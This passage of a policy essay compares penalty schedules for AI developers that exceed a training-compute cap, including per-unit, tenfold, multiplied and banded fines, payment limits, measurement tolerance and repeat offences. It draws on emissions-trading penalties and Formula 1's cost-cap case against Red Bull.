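A legislature could also multiply a base fine by the overrun. A base of $320 million is just enough to make every overrun unprofitable. Large overruns draw lower fines than under the charge per unit, because the developer owes at least the base fine for any breach and the fine can then rise more slowly. If the law sets the base at 1.6% of turnover, which is $320 million for this developer, the fine rises with both the company's turnover and the size of the breach.

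The last form divides overruns into bands and sets one fine for each band. The table's bands end at 2, 10 and 100 times the cap, and its fines are in millions of dollars. The racing developer gains an extra fixed sum from any breach, so it always breaks the cap and decides only how far to exceed it.

| Schedule | 1.1 times | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | Racing developer's choice | Fine reaches $5bn at |
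|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $869m per cap's worth of excess | 87 | 869 | 7,800 | 86,000 | Slightest overrun | 6.8 times |
| $2.1bn per tenfold overrun | 87 | 632 | 2,100 | 4,200 | Slightest overrun | 240 times |
| $320m multiplied by the overrun | 352 | 640 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 2.7 times | 15.6 times |
| Bands | 650 | 650 | 2,100 | 4,200 | 2 times | Not reached by 100 times |

All four schedules keep the ordinary developer within the cap, but they affect the racing developer differently. With the base fine, the racing developer's gain from more compute exceeds the added expected penalty until it reaches 2.7 times the cap. With bands, it goes to the top of the lowest band, because increasing compute from 1.1 to 2 times the cap doesn't raise the fine.

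The bands in the table work only because each fine is high enough to cancel the gain at the band's upper edge. If a legislature instead set each fine by a typical overrun in the band, which it might think fairer, a developer could profit by stopping at the upper edge. Fines of $300 million, $1.3 billion and $3 billion, for example, would roughly cancel the gains in the middle of the three bands, but a developer could earn about $150 million by stopping at exactly twofold, $350 million at tenfold and $500 million at a hundredfold. German drivers bunched below some of the steps in their fines, and a developer can plan its run far more precisely. Narrower bands reduce these profits, and with enough bands the schedule is almost smooth.

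### Errors about the gain and limits on what developers can pay

The charge per tenfold overrun looks best in the table, but it depends on a good estimate of the developer's gain. Suppose each tenfold step is really worth $1.2 billion. The expected penalty is only $1.05 billion per step, so the developer's profit keeps rising as the run grows, reaching $300 million at a hundredfold overrun. Under the charge per unit, the same underestimate leads the developer to stop at 1.2 times the cap, for a profit of about $8 million.

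In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell give a general reason for this weakness and favour basing liability on harm instead. When an act does far more harm than the offender gains from it, and the fine is based on the gain, even a small underestimate of the gain can make the act worthwhile. A fine based on harm would stay well above the gain despite a similar error. If a hundredfold overrun did $20 billion of expected harm, the fine at even odds would be $40 billion, and a regulator could underestimate the harm by half without making the run profitable.

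But few developers could pay $40 billion. Suppose the developer in the example could raise at most $5 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected penalty then never exceeds $2.5 billion under any schedule, so an overrun of more than about 316 times the cap is profitable.

A steep schedule can also lead a developer with limited money to commit a larger breach, because the fine for a smaller one already takes most of what it can pay. Suppose that beating a rival takes at least five times the permitted compute, and that doing so is valuable enough for the developer to break the cap regardless. Under the charge per unit, the fine is about $3.5 billion for a fivefold overrun and $5 billion, the most the developer can pay, for a hundredfold overrun. The larger run adds only $760 million to the expected penalty but $1.3 billion to the gain, so the developer chooses it. Under the charge per tenfold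 overrun, the fines are about $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion, and the developer stops at fivefold.

A legislature can add a safety margin to the charge per tenfold overrun, but the fines then reach the limit sooner. At $3 billion per tenfold step, the schedule still deters overruns when the gain is as high as $1.5 billion per step, but the fine reaches $5 billion at about 46 times the cap. The best compromise depends on whether the legislature is more likely to misjudge a company's assets or the value of a model it hasn't built, and the assets are usually easier to estimate. Regulators could also require developers to deposit money before any large lawful run, which would at least make the fine easier to collect.

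### Schemes that already price an excess

Environmental law has charged by the unit for decades. The EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (ETS), requires companies to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, a company that surrenders too few owes €100 for each missing allowance, an amount that rises every year with inflation. The charge was €40 in the first trading period (DEHSt, 2024).

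The US Acid Rain Program applies the same principle to sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations. The penalty is $2,000 per excess ton, multiplied by an inflation factor. The EPA (2025), the US environmental regulator, set that factor at 2.6001 for 2026, which makes the penalty $5,200 a ton. The company owes it automatically and must pay without waiting for a demand.

The European Union's regulation (2025) charges carmakers €95 for each gram per kilometre by which the average emissions of their new cars exceed a target, multiplied by the number of new cars. The formula has no ceiling, so a manufacturer that registered a million cars would owe €475 million for missing its target by 5 grams per kilometre and €4.75 billion for missing it by 50.

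An earlier version charged less for small breaches. From 2012 to 2018, according to the European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009), the charge per car was €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. The table shows what a manufacturer of a million cars would have owed under each version.

| Excess (grams per kilometre) | 2012–2018 | From 2019 |
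|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5m | €95m |
| 3 | €45m | €285m |
| 10 | €710m | €950m |

This shape would suit a compute cap if most slight overruns were accidents. It would do little to deter deliberate ones, because the first units of excess compute are worth the most to the developer. If the law charged only a tenth of the $869 million rate for the first 10% above the cap, a developer that trained at 1.1 times the cap would pay an average penalty of $4 million and gain $41 million.

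The charge per unit fits pollution better than compute. One more tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the danger from a model may rise slowly with compute and then jump. Companies in the ETS must also file independently verified emissions reports, so regulators probably learn of most excess tonnes. If regulators were certain to find every compute overrun, the charge per cap's worth of excess could fall from $869 million to $434 million.

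Both emissions markets also make companies replace the allowances they failed to surrender. Under the ETS Directive's *Article 16 Penalties*, a company that pays the penalty must still surrender the missing allowances the following year. The US statute, as published by GovInfo, requires the government to deduct allowances equal to the excess tonnage from the company's allocation for a later year. Without this duty, a company in the ETS would save money by paying the penalty whenever allowances cost more than the penalty. Because the company must still obtain the missing allowances, a breach costs more than compliance unless the price of allowances falls by more than the penalty before the company has to buy them.

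A compute law could copy this by deducting the excess from the developer's future limit. If each developer had a yearly budget of 10^25 FLOP, using twice that amount would cancel the next year's budget, and using ten times that amount would cancel the next nine years' budgets. The deduction rises with the overrun and costs the regulator little. But it would hardly matter to a developer that expected its illegal model to win the race within a year. It also wouldn't undo the harm from a dangerous model trained with a hundred times the cap, even if the developer had to forgo ninety-nine smaller models afterward.

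Unlimited charges may also be hard to keep in place. In 2025 the EU changed the rules so that carmakers' emissions in 2025, 2026 and 2027 count as a single average. ICCT, a research group on clean transport, expects manufacturers to emit more than the 2025 target allows and make up for it later, which allows substantial extra emissions. A government whose leading AI company owed a multibillion-dollar charge might be tempted to change the accounting in a similar way. Averaging would be worse for a compute cap than for cars, since a developer could offset one enormous run with several small ones.

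Formula 1 motor racing has two bands of penalties for overspending. Its governing body, the FIA, limits how much each team may spend in a year, and the *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) set the boundary between the bands at 2% over the limit. A team below that boundary must pay a fine and may also receive a minor sporting penalty, such as a reprimand or less testing. From 2%, a team must also lose points in the constructors' championship, and judges may exclude it from the championship for a time. Neither band has a fixed fine. The upper band has no upper limit, so a team that is 50% over faces the same list of penalties as one that is 3% over, though the judges could choose harsher ones.

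The procedure also changes with the size of the breach. Under rules quoted by Autosport, the FIA's staff could settle a minor overspend by agreement but had to send a larger one to the judges. Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* explains that a settlement can't include a deduction of points. A team near the limit for a minor overspend therefore has a strong reason to stay below it, while a team well above the limit has to rely on the judges' restraint.

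Red Bull, whose driver won the 2021 drivers' championship, broke these rules in their first full year. Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* puts its overspend at £1.864 million, or 1.6% of a limit of about £118 million. The minor band then extended to 5%. Red Bull paid $7 million, roughly three times the overspend at the exchange rate of the time, and lost 10% of its aerodynamic testing allowance for a year. Under the current rules, it would have lost championship points if it had spent another £500,000.

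The testing restriction may have hurt Red Bull more than the fine, because it directly reduced the team's ability to improve its car. But it's hard to tell from the case how penalties rise with the overspend, because the FIA took into account Red Bull's cooperation, the new and complex rules, and the lack of evidence of bad faith. A team planning a 4% overspend in 2022 couldn't have predicted from this decision how much more it would pay.

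### Measurement error and tolerance

Red Bull's case also shows how much the size of a breach can depend on accounting. The team reported costs of £114.3 million, comfortably within the limit. The FIA added £5.6 million that Red Bull had wrongly excluded or adjusted under thirteen headings, including catering, travel and the use of engines. The FIA also accepted that if the team had treated one tax credit correctly, the overspend would have been £433,000, or 0.37%, less than a quarter of the actual overspend.

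Disputes about fine-tuning or synthetic data could have the same effect under a compute cap. How much they matter depends on the schedule. Suppose inspectors can estimate a run's compute only to within 20%. Under the charge per unit, a 20% overestimate adds about $1.7 billion to the fine for a tenfold overrun and about $17 billion for a hundredfold overrun. Under the charge of $2.1 billion per tenfold overrun, the same error adds $166 million in both cases. With bands, most errors don't change the fine, but a small error near the edge of a band can change it substantially. A developer near ten times the cap would owe either $2.1 billion or $4.2 billion, and would spend heavily on lawyers and experts to show that it belonged in the lower band.

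A law can allow for error by ignoring small overruns. If it never charged for the first 5% above the cap, a developer that measured its compute carefully would use the extra 5%, which is worth $21 million in the example, so the cap would in effect be 5% higher. The law could instead forgive overruns of up to 5% but charge larger ones for their whole excess. Under the charge per tenfold overrun, a developer at 5.1% would then owe about $45 million, while one at 4.9% would owe nothing. This reduces the benefit of aiming for just under 5% but makes an honest mistake near that limit more expensive.

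Regulators could also charge only for the overrun they can prove. If their estimate of a run's compute could be 20% too high, they would divide it by 1.2 before calculating the fine. A run estimated at ten times the cap would count as 8.3 times the cap. Under the charge per tenfold overrun, this takes $166 million off the fine for both a tenfold and a hundredfold overrun, so the difference between the two fines stays the same. The legislature would have to set a slightly higher charge to keep the smaller overruns unprofitable.

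Developers that keep poor records shouldn't benefit from the uncertainty. The law could presume that chips ran at their full rated speed unless records show otherwise. A tenfold overrun on chips that ran at 40% of that speed would then count as a 25-fold one, and the fine would rise from $2.1 billion to about $2.9 billion. A developer with accurate records could avoid the extra $800 million by producing them.

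Formula 1 makes a similar distinction. Its officials may overlook inaccurate accounts when the error is below a certain share of the spending limit, as long as they treat every team equally. The tolerance applies only to reporting errors, so exceeding the limit by any amount still counts as an overspend.

### Precautions, intent and deployment

Two developers with the same overrun can create very different risks. One might train its model on a secure network, test it and keep it from the public, while the other releases it immediately. If fines are based only on FLOP, both developers pay the same amount, so the schedule gives them no reason to be careful once they have broken the cap.

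Lionel (2015), in *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution*, studies offenders who cause a basic harm and can spend money to make a worse one less likely. The fine for the basic harm should stay below the offender's total wealth, even when that harm is severe. Otherwise the offender has nothing left to lose if the worse harm occurs, and no financial reason to prevent it.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the amount a compute law should hold back. Suppose a developer with an illegal model can spend $50 million on security that reduces the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If regulators would fine it for the theft half the time, the additional fine must be at least

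$50 million ÷ (0.15 × 0.5) ≈ $667 million

The developer in the example can pay $5 billion, so the fine for the overrun itself should not exceed about $4.3 billion. The charge of $2.1 billion per tenfold overrun stays below that limit even at a hundred times the cap. The charge per unit exceeds it above about six times the cap.

A percentage discount for precautions can undermine the schedule. Halving the fine for any developer that tests its model would reduce the difference between the fines for a tenfold and a hundredfold overrun from $2.1 billion to $1.05 billion. The expected penalty would then be only $525 million higher for the larger run, about half of what the developer gains by choosing it. It is safer to set the basic fine high enough to deter a careful developer and add a surcharge for a careless one.

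Surcharges could cover deployment too. The EU car premium multiplies the excess emissions per kilometre by the number of vehicles, and a compute law could charge more for an illegal model with a million users than for one kept inside a laboratory. This would give a developer a reason to withdraw a model quickly. But the number of users is a poor measure of the danger from a model used for secret research, so keeping a model private shouldn't reduce the basic fine.

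Intent is harder to measure but often leaves evidence. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring developers to notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run, before it begins. Under a cap, regulators could compare the planned run with the actual one. A developer that planned to use 95% of the cap and reached 103% because it restarted a run looks much less culpable than one that reserved enough chips for a tenfold overrun. An accidental tenfold overrun is hardly credible, so intent matters most for small breaches, where reducing the penalty also weakens deterrence the least.

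### Higher fines for repeat offences

What a developer can pay also limits any increase for repeat offences. Suppose the law triples every fine for a second breach, as New York and Illinois do with their maximum penalties. Under the charge per tenfold overrun, the fine for a second breach would be $1.9 billion at twice the cap, $6.3 billion at ten times the cap and $12.6 billion at a hundred times, but the developer can pay only $5 billion. A repeat offender that is going to exceed the cap tenfold therefore has no financial reason to stop there. The first fine may also have reduced the amount it can pay.

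Adding a fixed amount to the fine for a second offence is a simple way to limit the conflict between escalation and marginal deterrence identified in *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency*. If the addition is $500 million whatever the size of the overrun, the fines for tenfold and hundredfold overruns are $2.6 billion and $4.7 billion, and the difference between them stays at $2.1 billion.

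Economists disagree about whether repeat offenders should pay more. In *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons finds that when offenders have limited wealth, the best sanction takes all of it for the first crime and nothing for the second. Such a fine would leave no room to punish larger first offences more heavily. In other work, Emons allows for law-abiding people who break the rule by accident, and finds that sanctions should fall with each offence if the benefit of the crime is small, but rise if it is large. The gain from exceeding a compute cap is large and accidents are possible, so this result supports some escalation.

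However, in a laboratory experiment reported in *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues found that fines that fell with repetition reduced risky behaviour more than fines that rose. It is unclear how far this result, which comes from individuals, applies to companies making billion-dollar decisions.

The case for escalation is strongest when the law limits fines for first offences. *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted* (Müller and Schmitz) shows that a very high fine for a second offence can then help to deter the first, because a first-time offender knows that another breach would be much more expensive. This works only for a developer that expects to be tempted again. *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2023) develops another explanation, that people learn from punishment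 what counts as wrong under the law. On this view, lenience towards first offenders makes most sense when the rules are new, as the FIA recognised in Red Bull's case. That would justify low fines for small accidental overruns during a transitional period for a compute cap, but there would be little to teach a company that had knowingly used a hundred times the cap.

### When the money runs out

Once a developer can't pay a larger fine, only other sanctions can increase the penalty for a larger breach. Regulators can match some of these sanctions to the size of an overrun more closely than others.

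Suspending a developer's right to train is the easiest penalty to scale with the overrun, because the length can vary. If the odds of detection are even, a suspension would have to last about nine months for a twofold overrun, two and a half years for a tenfold one and just over five years for a hundredfold one to cancel the developer's lead over lawful rivals. These figures rest on Ho and colleagues' very uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress, and the developer could still sell the model it had already trained. A regulator could also reduce the compute that a developer may use for a certain period, much as Red Bull lost a tenth of its testing allowance.

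The penalty from confiscating chips also rises with the overrun, at least for runs of the same length. Assuming each chip and its equipment are worth $40,000, losing the chips used for a 90-day run would cost the developer about $260 million after a twofold overrun, $1.3 billion after a tenfold one and $12.8 billion after a hundredfold one. A company without much cash can still lose its hardware, but many developers rent chips or buy them with borrowed money, so confiscation could fall mainly on a cloud provider or a lender. A developer could also reduce the loss by using fewer chips for longer.

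Revoking a licence is harsher than a fine and harder to grade. A developer that expects to lose its licence permanently for a tenfold overrun has nothing more to fear from a hundredfold one, so a regulator should reserve permanent revocation for the worst breaches. For lesser breaches, it could suspend the licence temporarily or restrict it to smaller models. A licence can also make fines easier to collect. In Formula 1, for example, a team that misses the deadline for paying a fine automatically loses the right to compete until it pays.

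Deletion of the illegal model doesn't need to be graded as a penalty, because the developer already loses more when the model is worth more. If the chance of detection is 50%, deletion removes half the expected gain. A fine of at most $1 billion for a tenfold overrun and $2 billion for a hundredfold one would offset the rest. These fines are half what would be needed without deletion, so the most a developer can pay would deter an overrun worth twice as much. Regulators would have to find every copy of the model, as well as any smaller models trained on its answers.

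A milder form of deletion would remove only the excess. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a regulator could let the developer keep the last copy saved before the run reached the cap. This would suit accidental overruns, since the developer would lose what it gained by exceeding the cap but keep its lawful work. It is too lenient for a deliberate breach, because a developer that escaped detection half the time would lose nothing by trying.

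Personal penalties remain available when a company has no money left. A law could bar executives from the industry, fine them or, for serious deliberate breaches, send them to prison, and each penalty can vary in length or amount. A manager's share of the gain is usually much smaller than the company's, so a penalty that would be trivial for the company may deter the person who approves the run. The company could cancel the effect of a personal fine by reimbursing the manager, which it can't do for a prison sentence.

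Formula 1 shows one way to organise personal liability. Its rules require certain team members to make declarations and meet other duties, and those who fail can receive anything from a warning to a suspension. The bands for overspending don't apply to them, so their penalties depend on their own conduct. The equivalent under a compute cap would be to punish an executive for signing a false declaration. To discourage larger overruns as well, the law would need heavier penalties for executives who knowingly approve them.
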